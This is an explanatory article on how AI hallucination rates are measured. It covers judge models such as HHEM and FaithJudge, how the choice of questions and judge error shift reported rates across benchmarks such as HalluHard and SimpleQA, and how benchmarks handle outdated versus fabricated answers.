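The company Vectara has published a leaderboard of hallucination rates since 2023, the longest-running comparison for summaries and other answers that should come from a document. Vectara built a model called HHEM to check whether each summary agrees with its source.

Vectara has changed both the documents and the judge. Its new leaderboard uses a larger and harder dataset, meant to challenge models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its rates aren't comparable with those from the previous version. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a paper from the company, acknowledges limitations in current detection methods and introduces a replacement, FaithJudge. FaithJudge is a language model that judges new answers using examples of hallucinations that people have already marked. It covers question answering and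 descriptions of data as well as summaries.

Errors by the judge matter most when hallucinations are rare. Suppose a model writes 1,000 summaries, 20 of them faulty, and the judge catches 16 of those but also flags 29 (3%) of the sound ones. The leaderboard would show a rate of 4.5% when the true rate is 2%. A second model with twice as many faulty summaries would show 6.1%, which is only about a third higher.

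Professional work calls for a stricter standard, since one invented clause can spoil a contract. In its version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, a set of 120 private legal tasks, Artificial Analysis checks each piece of work against the source documents and gives no credit to work with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

### The effect of the questions and the grader

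The choice of questions can change the hallucination rate more than the choice of model. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models had a rate of around 1% on LongFact, a test of long answers on well-documented topics, even without web search. On ChatGPT traffic, with browsing, 4.5% of GPT-5's claims were incorrect. In the HalluHard conversations, GPT-5 with thinking but without search had a rate of 64.8%. This figure counts unsupported citations as well as false claims, but most of the gap arises because HalluHard asks for detailed, sourced answers on specialised subjects.

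Benchmark makers also tend to discard questions once models can answer them, as Artificial Analysis and Vectara both did. This keeps a test useful for ranking models, but published rates can stay high even as models improve. The figure from ChatGPT's traffic is closer to an ordinary user's experience than any of the hard tests. However, it comes from OpenAI's assessment of its own models, and those models are now more than a year old.

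When a model answers nearly every question on a test correctly, faults in the test can account for much of its measured error rate. GPT-5 with thinking and web search correctly answers 95.1% of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. An estimated 3% of those questions are faulty, so more than half of the model's remaining errors could be errors in the answer key.

Fan and colleagues checked their judge against two people who had reviewed more than 120 claims about research papers. The judge's decisions matched theirs 97.0% of the time on whether a reference was correct and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The two people agreed with each other 93.5% and 92.5% of the time, respectively. If all the judge's disagreements about support went in the same direction, its rates could be about 12 points too high or too low. If they went in both directions, the errors would partly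 cancel. An older method that uses only the short previews in search results matched the people's decisions about support 81.8% of the time.

Şenol and colleagues sorted replies with fixed rules instead of a language model. Two people labelled 560 of the replies without seeing how the rules had sorted them, and they agreed on all but 25. The differences between models were larger under the rules than under these labels, so the gaps between models' scores in the study are probably somewhat too wide.

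Mistakes in running a test can also affect the results. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised the model's results on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, because it had misconfigured the original test. OpenAI also warns that the card's safety scores should generally not be compared with those in earlier cards, because graders and datasets change over time.

### Outdated or fabricated?

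None of these benchmarks counts outdated answers separately from fabricated ones. If AA-Omniscience included a question about the museum's director, the outdated answer "Adams" and an invented name would both count as incorrect. SimpleQA avoids the issue by using only questions whose answers should not change.

HalluHard does not count outdated facts as hallucinations, because Fan and colleagues define hallucination as a lack of grounding and treat stale training data as a different kind of failure. If a model cites a medical guideline from 2019 and describes it accurately, the claim passes, even if a newer guideline has replaced it. Tests that check answers against a supplied text likewise pass an answer that repeats an outdated document.

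Şenol and colleagues come closest, because a third of the questions that models had to answer from memory were about events after the cutoff. Across all 14 models, only 4.8% of replies to these questions were both correct and unhedged. But the study labels a wrong reply the same way whether the model named the previous office-holder or made someone up. Distinguishing these errors requires a dated list of earlier answers, like the one Elbadry and colleagues used for small open models.
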